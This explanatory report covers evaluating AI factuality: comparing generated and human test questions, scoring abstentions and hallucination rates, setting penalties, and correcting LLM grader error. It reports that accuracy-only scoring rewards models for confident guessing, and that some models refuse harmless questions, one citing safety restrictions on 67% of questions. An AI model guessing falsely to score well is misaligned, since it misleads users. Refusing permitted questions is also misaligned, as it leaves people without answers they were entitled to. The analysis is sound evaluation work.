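To compare two rankings, researchers often use Kendall's tau (τ), which looks at every pair of systems and checks whether both tests put the same one ahead:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose a human-written test ranks four systems A, B, C, D, and a generated test ranks them A, C, B, D. The rankings match on five of the six pairs and differ only on B and C, so Kendall's τ is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. With so few systems, a high value can easily be luck. Four of the 24 possible orders give 0.67 or more, so a test that ranked the systems at random would score this high one time in six.

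*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) compares human and generated questions for testing systems that answer from documents. Two of its four datasets use Wikipedia articles, and the other two use documentation from the software company Pegasystems, with real questions from its users. Each dataset had 94 to 100 human questions and 100 written by GPT-4o.

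One experiment kept the answering model the same and varied whether the system received up to one, five or ten passages, or ten with no minimum relevance. These four settings ranked mostly alike on human and generated questions. Agreement between the rankings averaged τ = 0.84 for BLEU, which counts phrases that an answer shares with the reference answer, and 0.67 for two other measures of similarity. It averaged 0.08 for a measure of how well the search ranks relevant passages. The top passage was usually enough to answer the generated questions, but often not enough for those in most of the human sets.

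In the other experiment, retrieval stayed the same and the answering model varied, with five models on three datasets and four on the last. Agreement was now often low and sometimes negative, so relying on the generated questions could have led to choosing the wrong model. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the generated questions were simpler and more specific, which matters more when models differ in style. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, may also have had an advantage because it wrote the reference answers.

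There are reasons to doubt both results. More passages generally gave better scores on both kinds of question, so the retrieval settings may have been easy to rank. BLEU and similar measures only measure how closely an answer resembles a reference answer, not whether it is true. In the human tests, the reference answers for the two company datasets started as a deployed assistant's replies, which an expert then edited, so they may favour models that write like that assistant. The researchers ran no significance tests because the study compared so few systems.

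Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, found that even retrieval settings can be hard to compare with generated questions. They tested three search set-ups for a university chatbot in Warsaw, using 1,851 generated questions and 322 collected from students in a survey. A single page in the collection could answer only 165 of the students' questions. The table gives the share of questions for which the right page was among the first five results:

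| Search set-up | Generated questions | Students' questions | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChromaDB, by meaning | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
| Qdrant, by meaning | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
| Qdrant, by meaning and keywords | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |

Keyword search helped with the generated questions, which averaged 15.7 words, but not with the students' questions, which averaged 6.8. Kucia and Gawlik say the ranking inverts, but the difference between 54.5% and 52.7% is only three questions, so it is safer to say that the slowest set-up lost its advantage. The students' questions were also so concentrated on a few subjects that a program returning the same five popular pages every time would also have scored 54.5%.

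Agreement depends on the model that writes the questions as well. Majurski and Matuszek generated questions from the source texts of twelve existing datasets and tested 13 models on both the old and the new questions. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which has the same range as τ but isn't directly comparable with it:

| Model that wrote the questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
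| Five models together | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.25 | 0.42 |

A stronger model didn't always write a better test. GPT-4.1 mini wrote long questions with so much detail that every model scored nearly 100% in multiple choice. The high correlations may be somewhat inflated, because a language model had rewritten most of the human questions to make sense without the source text.

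Averages can hide disagreement about individual subjects, which matters to a buyer who needs a model for one domain. In *YourBench*, the generated questions reproduced the models' average ranking on MMLU, but across the 56 combinations of subject and model, their results had a rank correlation of only 0.30 with those from the original questions. This could be partly because the generated questions were harder in some subjects than in others, which wouldn't affect the order of models within a subject. Even so, reproducing the average ranking doesn't show that the test would rank models correctly in a single subject such as law.

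A tester can revise a poor test until it reproduces a known ranking, but the revised test may fit only the models in that ranking. In *EvalBuilder*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents revise tests this way for two expensive coding benchmarks. The agents could see the reference scores of seven models, and the researchers held back three others. The best generated tests ordered 69% of model pairs correctly on one benchmark and 62% on the other (τ of about 0.38 and 0.24). One agent's test ordered 70% of pairs correctly among the seven visible models but only 14% of the pairs that involved a hidden one. Coding tasks are very different from factual questions, but factuality tests carry the same risk.

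### Are synthetic problems as hard as natural ones?

Sometimes the situation that a tester cares about is too rare in real data. Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseRAG*, wanted to know whether models point out contradictions between the documents they receive. In material from Chinese companies' operational logs they had only 27 natural conflicts, so they added 282 synthetic ones, in which a language model had written passages contradicting the originals. They then compared 13 models on both kinds:

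| Average over the models | Natural | Synthetic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts recognised | 36.0% | 32.2% | 0.12 |
| Responses that followed every instruction | 16.0% | 15.6% | 0.83 |
| Instructions followed | 79.3% | 76.7% | below 0.001 |
| Claims supported by the documents | 82.7% | 68.4% | below 0.001 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. Miao and colleagues take the high p-values in the first two rows as a sign that the synthetic conflicts are as difficult as natural ones. But a high p-value shows only that the data are compatible with no difference. The data may be equally compatible with a large difference, especially when the sample is small. For a single model that recognises 36% of 27 conflicts, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way.

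Testing 13 models doesn't solve this problem, because all of them saw the same 27 natural conflicts. If those conflicts happened to be unusually easy, every model would have scored higher as a result. The calculation treats the models as the sample and doesn't account for chance in which conflicts turned up.

To show that two rates are equal for practical purposes, a researcher must choose a margin in advance and show that the difference lies within it. Miao and colleagues also ran such a test, but with a margin of 20 points. If models recognised 36% of natural conflicts and 16% of synthetic ones, the difference would be at the edge of this margin, although models would recognise natural conflicts more than twice as often. The 14-point difference in supported claims that the study found significant also falls within this margin. With a stricter margin of 10 points and recognition rates around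 a third, a tester would need nearly 400 conflicts of each kind for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence.

### A validation procedure for a deployer

An organisation can check its own generated test on all three counts. The sample sizes below assume a test of about 1,000 items and an error rate of around 10%.

1. Decide in advance how much disagreement is acceptable, for example that the error rate on the generated test must be within five points of the rate on real questions.
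2. Draw 200 items at random and have two experts check them independently against the documents. They should record whether the reference answer is true, whether the documents support it, and whether the question has only one answer and makes sense on its own. If they find 10 bad items, the true share is probably between 3% and 9%. A language model can help to find suspicious items, but it shouldn't replace the experts. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared one person's ratings of 50 generated tasks with those of three model judges, and a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties ranged from 0.32 to 0.67.
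3. Collect 300 real questions from logs, emails or a survey of future users, including questions that the documents can't answer. Kucia and Gawlik suggest 50 to 100, which is enough to see how real questions differ from generated ones, but too few for a useful error rate.
4. Run the complete system on the 300 questions, once each, and have two experts mark every answer that contains a false statement. With an error rate of 10%, the margin is about 3.4 points. At ten minutes per answer, this takes the experts 100 hours in total.
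5. Compare this rate with the one from the generated test. The difference has a margin of about four points, so the observed rates must be within roughly one point of each other to show that the true ones are within five. If they aren't, the generated test can still help to find weak topics, but the organisation should take its error rate from the real questions.
6. Check the link between test answers and longer writing. Choose 100 facts that the model got right on the test and 100 that it got wrong (or all of them if there are fewer), and write a request for each that calls for a longer answer containing the fact. One answer per fact is enough, since repeated answers add little. The requests must make the fact hard to avoid, or many answers will be neutral, as in the FACTOR study.
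7. To use the test for ranking, run at least six systems on both the generated and the real questions, including different answering models and not just different retrieval settings. With six systems, a τ of 0.73 or more would occur by chance less than 3% of the time. Anyone who revises the test to improve the ranking should keep two further systems out of sight until the end.

An organisation choosing between only two systems can skip the last step and compare them directly on the real questions. If one system is right and the other wrong on a fifth of the questions, it needs about 150 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in accuracy, and about 600 for a five-point difference.

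## How should a refusal to answer be scored?

Marking every reply as right or wrong leaves no category for abstentions. If a nurse asks for the maximum dose of a drug and the model replies "I don't know", the reply contains nothing false, but the nurse still needs the figure. How a test scores such replies can determine which model ranks higher, and there are at least three ways of counting them in published "hallucination rates".

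### Three rates with one name

Suppose three models each receive the same 1,000 questions:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 600 | 400 | 800 |
| Wrong | 300 | 100 | 150 |
| Abstentions | 100 | 500 | 50 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 30% | 10% | 15% |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempted questions | 33% | 20% | 16% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 75% | 17% | 75% |

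Each of the last three rows appears in recent work as a measure of hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, divide by all questions. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know2Guess*, divide by attempted questions. For AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues use

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

where i is the number of incorrect answers, p the number of partially correct ones (such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8) and a the number of abstentions. All three rates concern factuality, because graders compare the answers with reference answers and not with a supplied document.

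The first rate shows how often a user who asks a question will get a false answer. The second shows how far to trust an answer the model gives. The AA-Omniscience rate describes what a model does when it fails to answer correctly, so it is a poor measure of how often the model fails. A and C both have a rate of 75%, although C makes half as many false statements as A.

The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate can get worse as a model improves. If C learned the answers to the 50 questions it had declined, its rate would rise from 75% to 100%, because every remaining failure would be a wrong answer. This would also lower C's score on Artificial Analysis's widely used Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. C's combined points from these two components would fall from 9.25 to 8.5.

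The hallucination rate is also easy to misread because it covers only the questions that the model didn't answer correctly. GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%, so it gave false answers to 86% of the remaining 43% of questions. That is 37% of all questions, or about 0.65 false answers for every correct one. The website Live in the Future instead divided 86% by 57% and concluded that the model gives about 1.5 false answers for every correct one.

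### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Many tests report only accuracy, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. An abstention then scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. If a model's best guess at the date of a statute has a 10% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.1 points on average, which is more than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues proved in 2025 that abstaining is never the best strategy under such scoring, however unsure the model is. The proof also covers systems with search, which still gain from guessing when the search finds nothing useful.

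"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that giving no credit for abstaining helps explain why models still invent facts after training meant to stop it. Developers choose their data, methods and final models partly by test scores, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks in the paper's 2025 review gave no such credit. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, the company's o4-mini answers slightly more questions correctly than its GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost everything and is wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors.

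In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple way of reducing false answers on four leading models of late 2025. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if it judges that its two answers disagree. Every model gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. The experiment supports the claim about incentives, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in released models comes from the pursuit of test scores.

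How to score refusals will remain an issue even as models improve. Kalai and colleagues point out in a summary for OpenAI that accuracy can't reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. For example, a company's policy may not cover a customer's case.

### The penalty and the confidence threshold

The usual remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers, as some school exams do. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model's answer has probability q of being right, the expected score from answering is

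q − (1 − q) × L

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero, which means when q is greater than L / (1 + L). If t stands for that threshold, then

L = t / (1 − t)

A tester who wants answers only above 75% confidence should therefore deduct three points for each error. At exactly 75%, three right answers earn three points and the one wrong answer loses them again. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for 75% as two points, which is a slip.)

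This table applies four penalties to the models from the first example, with scores per 100 questions:

| Points lost per wrong answer | Worth answering above | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 1 | 50% | 30 | 30 | 65 |
| 3 | 75% | −30 | 10 | 35 |
| 9 | 90% | −210 | −50 | −55 |

A scores higher than B on accuracy, the same as B when the penalty for a wrong answer is one point, and lower than B at any higher penalty. C scores higher than B until the penalty reaches eight points. At nine points, all three score below zero, and a system that answered nothing would outscore them.

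The Omniscience Index uses a penalty of one point:

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

where c is the number of correct answers. It runs from −100 to 100, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones.

### What SimpleQA's F-score rewards

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA with a different solution. (They are not the Wei and colleagues who developed SAFE.) A grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The F-score is the harmonic mean of two shares, correct answers among all questions and correct answers among attempted ones. With c correct, i incorrect and n not attempted, it simplifies to

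F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

A guess adds 2 to the bottom of the fraction, and also 2 to the top if it is right, while an abstention adds only 1 to the bottom. A wrong answer therefore lowers the score more than an abstention does, but guessing is still the better choice when the chance of being right is above about half the model's current F-score. A model with an F-score of 38% gains from any guess that it is more than 19% sure of. This threshold is lower than the one given by Wei and colleagues, who warn that a model still gains by guessing whenever it is at least 50% sure.

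The 2024 results show the effect:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score | Score with a one-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 35.0 | −7.2 |

GPT-4o had the higher F-score although it gave far more false answers. As with AA-Omniscience, the error rates are inflated, because SimpleQA's builders kept only questions that at least one of four responses from OpenAI models got wrong. Wei and colleagues proposed a fixed penalty as an alternative to the F-score that avoids this loophole, and Jackson and colleagues based the Omniscience Index on that proposal.

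### Current results on AA-Omniscience

Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. It also now calls the index the "net score". The 2026 column below comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page as of early December 2026. The two columns use different questions, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of progress.

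| Measure | Leader, November 2025 | Leader, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Grok 4, 39% | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max), 79% |
| Omniscience Index or net score | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max), 67 |
| Lowest hallucination rate | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 26% | Gemini 4 Carbon (Medium), 4% |

In 2025, a different model led on each measure. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were equally accurate, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%. This means GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions, and Grok 4 to about 39%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate but answered only 16% of the questions correctly.

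In 2026, three settings of Claude Fable 5.2 take the top three places for both accuracy and net score, but none has one of the three lowest hallucination rates. With 79% right and a net score of 67, the leading setting must have answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, or roughly 57% of those it didn't get right. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model judging by its name, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. It probably declines most of the questions, so few buyers would want it.

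Gemini 4 Carbon is a more serious alternative. Its net score can't be above 64, the score in third place, so it answered at most about two thirds of the questions correctly. If it got 60% right, a hallucination rate of 4% would mean wrong answers to 1.6% of all questions. With a penalty of three points per wrong answer, it would score 55 and Claude Fable 5.2 would score 43. A buyer for whom errors are especially harmful therefore needs the underlying counts as well as the net score.

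### The model that never answers

A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would score zero on the Omniscience Index. When the index launched in 2025, that score would have placed the program fourth among 36 models, since only three scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge the problem but note that no real model behaved this way. The model that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%.

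One suggestion for a future version of the test is to deduct half a point for each wrong answer instead of a full point. A model that answered all of 100 questions and got half right would then score 25, while a program that never answers would score zero. But this change would also lower the confidence above which a model should answer from 50% to 33%. That would reward more guessing, which is undesirable in medicine or law.

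Zero seems a fair score for a program that never answers, because it does no harm and is of no use. If the penalty is right, a model with a negative score does more harm than good on the questions tested. The same model could score well above zero on customers' questions, which are usually easier than those in AA-Omniscience.

### Needless refusals

A test made up only of unanswerable questions would give the silent program full marks. Meng and colleagues avoid this by mixing two kinds of question. Know2Guess has 960 questions with known answers, taken from existing datasets, and 240 that should have none, because they concern invented people and records or leave out necessary information. The main score, reliability, is the share of all questions on which the model either answers correctly or rightly abstains. These are results for three of the nine open models, on the 1,080 questions in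 the test set:

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions | Correct on answerable questions | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 36% | 34% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92% | 6% | 48% | 57% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11% | 0.1% | 41% | 35% |

Qwen3-8B looks perfect on the unanswerable questions but declines more than a third of the others. Qwen3.5-9B has the best reliability.

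Declining an answerable question is the right choice when the model doesn't know the answer, though Meng and colleagues call such abstentions unnecessary. To find out whether the model knew the answers, a tester can ask it the declined questions again and require a best guess. At a threshold of 75%, Model B would have been right to decline its 500 questions as a group if it then got 200 of them (40%) right, but far too cautious if it got 450 (90%) right.

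The models might also have identified the unanswerable questions by their style. A simple classifier that used only words and letter sequences separated them from the answerable ones with an AUROC of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance. A company's own test would be better if it used real customers' questions that the documents can't answer.

Models sometimes refuse for reasons unrelated to what they know. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, cited policy or safety restrictions on 67% of the questions, including harmless ones. Testers should count such refusals separately from those caused by missing knowledge, because the remedy is different.

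Test builders also have to decide how to score hedged answers. SimpleQA's grader marks a false answer as incorrect even if the model adds that it isn't sure. AA-Omniscience's grading instructions include an example in which a model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment, but that it could have been either of two philosophers. The instructions classify this as an abstention. A model that habitually hedges could therefore have a lower error rate on AA-Omniscience than on SimpleQA, even if it behaves the same way on both.

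### The influence of the prompt

How readily a model abstains depends on its instructions. AA-Omniscience tells models in its prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, while a deployed assistant's prompt may omit this or emphasize helpfulness.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change how often a model abstains. Meng and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B a shorter version of their standard prompt that still let it answer or abstain. It abstained on 73% of unanswerable questions, up from 11%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell only from 41% to 37%. Across four prompts, its reliability ranged from 28% to 44%. Qwen2.5-3B scored almost the same with the standard and shorter prompts, so the effect is hard to predict. All the models in the study were fairly small, and larger ones may vary less.

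Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. The prompt might say that an abstention earns 75% of the credit for a right answer and a wrong answer earns nothing. This sets the same confidence threshold for answering as a three-point penalty for wrong answers. Without a stated rule, the prompt doesn't indicate how cautious the model should be, and no model can respond in the best way for every penalty unless it is always right.

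In this test, the four leading models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough. With penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero on SimpleQA. This time, the method of answering twice improved the scores at every penalty, including zero. At zero, though, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so that result comes from a somewhat different method.

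An organisation should test with the exact prompt it will deploy. It can try several versions on one set of questions, keep the one with the best penalised score, and measure the final result on a separate set. An instruction to answer only when 90% sure is worth trying, but the organisation has to check the measured error rate to see whether the model follows it. Wei and colleagues found in 2024 that models consistently overstated their confidence.

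### Choosing a penalty from the cost of an error

Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical for a public benchmark to base its penalty on real harm, because harm depends on the application and its users. A deploying organisation has one application in mind, so it can make an estimate:

L = (cost of a wrong answer − cost of an abstention) / (cost of an abstention − cost of a right answer)

Take a shop whose staff handle every question that the model declines, at $6 each. A wrong answer costs $24 on average in refunds and repeat calls, and a right one costs almost nothing. The penalty is (24 − 6) / 6, or three points, so the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. For 1,000 questions, the costs with the models from the first example would be:

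| | Cost |
|---|---|
| Staff answer everything | $6,000 |
| Model A | $7,800 |
| Model B | $5,400 |
| Model C | $3,900 |

A score of zero means the shop would spend $6,000, the same as without a model. Model A answers 600 questions correctly but scores −30, so it would lose the shop money.

The formula also accounts for needless refusals. If handing a question to staff cost $12 instead of $6, the penalty would fall to one point and the model should answer more often. In a hospital where a pharmacist can look up a dose for $10 and a wrong dose costs $1,000 on average, the penalty would be 99 points and the threshold 99%. None of the three models would be acceptable there. If a pharmacist checked every answer before anyone acted on it, the average cost of a wrong answer would be much lower, but the calculation would have to include the cost of checking.

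The harm from a wrong answer varies within a domain too, so it makes sense to sort the questions into a few classes and give each its own penalty. The organisation should set the penalties before it sees any results, or it may be tempted to pick ones that favour the model it already prefers.

A rough estimate of the penalty is often enough. In the example, at any penalty up to five points, C is the best choice and is cheaper than having staff answer everything, so the shop doesn't need to know whether the true penalty is two or four. Meng and colleagues varied the credit for abstaining on unanswerable questions from 0.5 to 1.5 times the credit for a right answer. The top three models kept their ranks, while two weaker ones swapped places.

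A higher penalty for wrong answers means that more questions are needed to measure the score precisely. Suppose a model gets 80% of 300 questions right and 5% wrong, and declines the rest. With a penalty of one point, it scores 75, with a 95% margin of error of about 6 points. With a penalty of nine, it scores 35, but the margin is about 25 points because the score depends heavily on 15 wrong answers. Reducing that margin to 10 points would take about 1,800 questions.

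## How far can automatic graders be trusted, and how are their errors corrected?

All the tests described so far except FACTOR depend on a grader, usually a language model, whose mistakes distort the measured error rate. An organisation can have people mark some of the same answers, estimate how often the grader is wrong, and use that estimate to correct the measured rate.

### How often graders agree with people

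Grading is easiest when the grader has a reference answer and only needs to decide whether a reply matches it. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) used NVIDIA's Nemotron-Super-v1.5 to mark answers from 36 models on 15 tasks, including exam questions, mathematics and questions about a passage. Eleven people marked a random sample of the same answers, and 97.5% of their 3,212 marks agreed with the model's. Software that compares text by fixed rules did much worse, since it can reject "2$" when the reference answer is "2.00". On questions about a passage, the software understated the accuracy of 13 well-known models by 12 to 31 points.

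Agreement is lower for longer answers. The graders in *BLUEX v2* (2026) marked open-ended answers to Brazilian university entrance exams against a list of criteria. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a grader compared GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes with official answers. Chen and colleagues had a commercial model judge whether answers about long documents were faithful to those documents.

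| What the grader marked | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers (Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues) | 97.5% | – | – |
| Exam answers (*BLUEX v2*) | 87.0% and 89.5% | 0.64 and 0.69 | 94.5%, kappa 0.82 |
| Legal answers (*Beyond Case Law*) | 88.3% | 0.74 (calculated) | kappa 0.88 |
| Answers about long documents (Chen and colleagues) | 74.9% | – | – |

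People find the last task hard too. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two annotators who agreed were right 89% of the time. The comparison with the grader is rough because the annotators marked sentences and the grader marked whole answers. Agreement between people is a sensible standard for a grader, and *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which covers answers from RAG systems, uses a kappa of 0.801 between people as its baseline. Claim checkers can fall far below that, as VeriScore did in the SciFactCheck pilot, where people also agreed poorly.

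### Why raw agreement flatters a grader

When few answers are false, a grader that finds no errors can have higher accuracy than one that finds most of them. Suppose 100 of 2,000 answers are false. A grader that passes every answer is right 95% of the time. A grader that catches 90 of the false answers but wrongly flags 95 of the 1,900 true ones is right 94.75% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), which uses it for graders of short factual answers, gives the formula

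κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. For the program that passes everything, both are 95%, so kappa is 0. The real grader flags 9.25% of the answers, so chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.0925 + 0.95 × 0.9075, or 86.7%, and kappa is 0.61. Whether that is good depends on the convention. *Replacing Judges with Juries* calls a kappa above 0.6 moderate, while *BLUEX v2* calls the same range substantial.

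Kappa also changes with the share of false answers. If half of the answers were false, the same grader would have a kappa of 0.85. It is therefore more useful to report two separate figures:

- Sensitivity is the share of false statements that the grader catches, here 0.90.
- Specificity is the share of true statements that it passes, here 0.95.

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, show how much a single figure can hide. They compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with cheaper "decision models", which return only a verdict and its probability. On answers that had to stay within a supplied text, GPT-6 Sol and a decision model called pplx had the same balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), at 82.7%. The last two columns give the rates that each would report at two true rates of ungrounded answers:

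| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported if the true rate is 5% | Reported if it is 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 94.1% | 71.2% | 32% | 52% |
| pplx | 68.5% | 96.8% | 6% | 26% |

When errors are rare, GPT-6 Sol would overstate the error rate sixfold, but it would still be the better choice for finding suspicious answers for a person to review. Its stated confidence is little help in spotting its mistakes, because it was at least 90% confident in 69% of its wrong verdicts across the study.

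### When the human labels are wrong

Some of a grader's apparent mistakes are really mistakes in the human labels. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for such mistakes in 1,749 examples from 14 datasets. Each example pairs a document with a statement, and the label records whether the document supports it, so the study concerns groundedness. Each example took a person about four minutes to check, so the team used language models to narrow down the search:

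1. Four models judged every example and explained their verdicts. The team kept the 40% of examples on which at least one model disagreed with the label.
2. Three model judges examined the explanations. One looked for missing parts, one for a mismatch between reasoning and verdict, and one for unsound steps. An example stayed in only if all three approved, which left 344.
3. Two of the researchers read each remaining example with the model's reasoning. They decided whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything was debatable.

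Of 344 examples, two researchers found that 117 had wrong labels and 159 were ambiguous. The model was wrong in the other 68. In one ambiguous case, a reader who didn't know Manchester United's nickname might not accept that "Red Devils" and "United" are the same football club. The researchers initially agreed on only 52.4% of the examples and had to re-examine many of them.

The team corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous examples and ranked nine graders again. The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported statements:

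| Grader | Original labels | Cleaned labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) |

MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, went from slightly ahead of o1 to four points behind. Its exact rank matters less because half a point separates it from fourth place.

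The method probably exaggerates the change somewhat. It checks only examples where at least one of the four language models disagreed with the label, so it misses wrong labels that all four agreed with. Every correction therefore moves a label towards a general language model's answer, which tends to help similar models more than MiniCheck. The team left the four models out of the ranking, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them. People made the final decisions, but only after reading a model's argument. Seo and colleagues also warn against applying their 16% share of bad examples to the original datasets, because they had filtered and rebalanced the data.

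An organisation can use the same method on its own labels, and should also include a random sample of the examples on which the models and the label agree. The study also found that adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved nearly every model's grading and raised o1's score to 88.7, the best in the study.

### Which answers graders misjudge

*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five graders on 14 sets of statements and documents. These graders are old now, but two of the biases the paper found are worth checking for in any groundedness grader.

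First, the graders relied on how much wording a statement shared with the document. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported statements that copied most of their wording from the document. They also tended to reject supported statements that paraphrased heavily. They could therefore pass a model that copies a contract nearly word for word but drops a "not", and fail one that accurately explains the contract in plain language.

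The second bias affects graders that can only read a document in pieces. If a statement combines facts from pages 2 and 40, no single piece supports it. Godbole and Jia ran the same grader on whole documents and on pieces of 500 tokens. When the words a statement shared with the document ended up in different pieces, more than 10% of verdicts changed to "unsupported" on 8 of 11 datasets.

Graders also differ in how strict they are, so an organisation can't assume that its grader will overstate a model's error rate rather than understate it. The grader in *BLUEX v2* was slightly lenient, while the one in *Beyond Case Law* rejected answers that were consistent with the official answer but less specific. On one set of dialogue summaries, Godbole and Jia's five graders all had balanced accuracies of 68% to 72%, but three of them understated every system's error rate and two overstated it. GPT-4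 Turbo's estimate was up to 13 points too low for single statements and 30 points too low for whole summaries.

There is less evidence on whether graders favour their own model's answers when checking facts. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), Llama 3.1 70B marked its own answers to TruthfulQA questions, and its agreement with human graders had a kappa of 0.74. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, reached 0.78 on the same answers. But kappa doesn't show the direction of the errors, so these figures don't show whether Llama marked its own answers too leniently.

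Related graders make the same mistakes. When Chen and colleagues added three worked examples to their model judge's prompt, the new version's verdicts matched the original judge's labels 93% of the time and human labels 74% of the time. Agreement between two model graders is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

### Recovering the true error rate

This is how the grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 marks the 2,000 answers from the earlier example:

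| | False answers | True answers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 95 | 185 |
| Passed | 10 | 1,805 | 1,815 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

The true error rate is 5%, but the grader flags 185 of 2,000 answers as false, or 9.25%. More than half of these flags are false alarms, because there are 19 true answers for every false one.

If e is the true error rate, then

observed rate = e × sensitivity + (1 − e) × (1 − specificity)

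Solving for e gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which its two authors published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

e = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In this example, the formula gives (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425 / 0.85, or 5%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the formula to language models. They define sensitivity and specificity in terms of correct answers, so the two terms swap places in their version.

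In the legal study, people marked 28.0% of GPT-4o's answers wrong, while the grader marked 37.9% wrong. The grader's sensitivity was 0.97 and its specificity was 0.85, so it would mark about 15% of a perfect system's answers wrong. If it flagged 20% of another system's answers, the corrected error rate would be about 6%, assuming the grader's sensitivity and specificity were the same for both systems.

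When errors are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on the specificity. If the true specificity in the first example were 0.93 and the organisation used 0.95, the corrected rate would be 7.2% instead of 5%. If the true specificity were 0.97, the corrected rate would be 2.8%. Overestimating the sensitivity by ten points would change the corrected rate by only about half a point.

The organisation has to estimate both figures from answers that people have marked, which adds uncertainty. Leaving out small-sample adjustments, the 95% margin that Lee and colleagues use is

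1.96 × √( r(1 − r)/n + e² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − e)² × c(1 − c)/m₂ ) / (s + c − 1)

where r is the observed rate, n the number of automatic grades, s the sensitivity, c the specificity, and m₁ and m₂ the numbers of false and true answers that people marked. With 10,000 automatic grades and 200 human ones (10 false answers and 190 true), the margin is about 3.7 points. Using the 200 human grades alone and ignoring the grader would give about 3.0 points.

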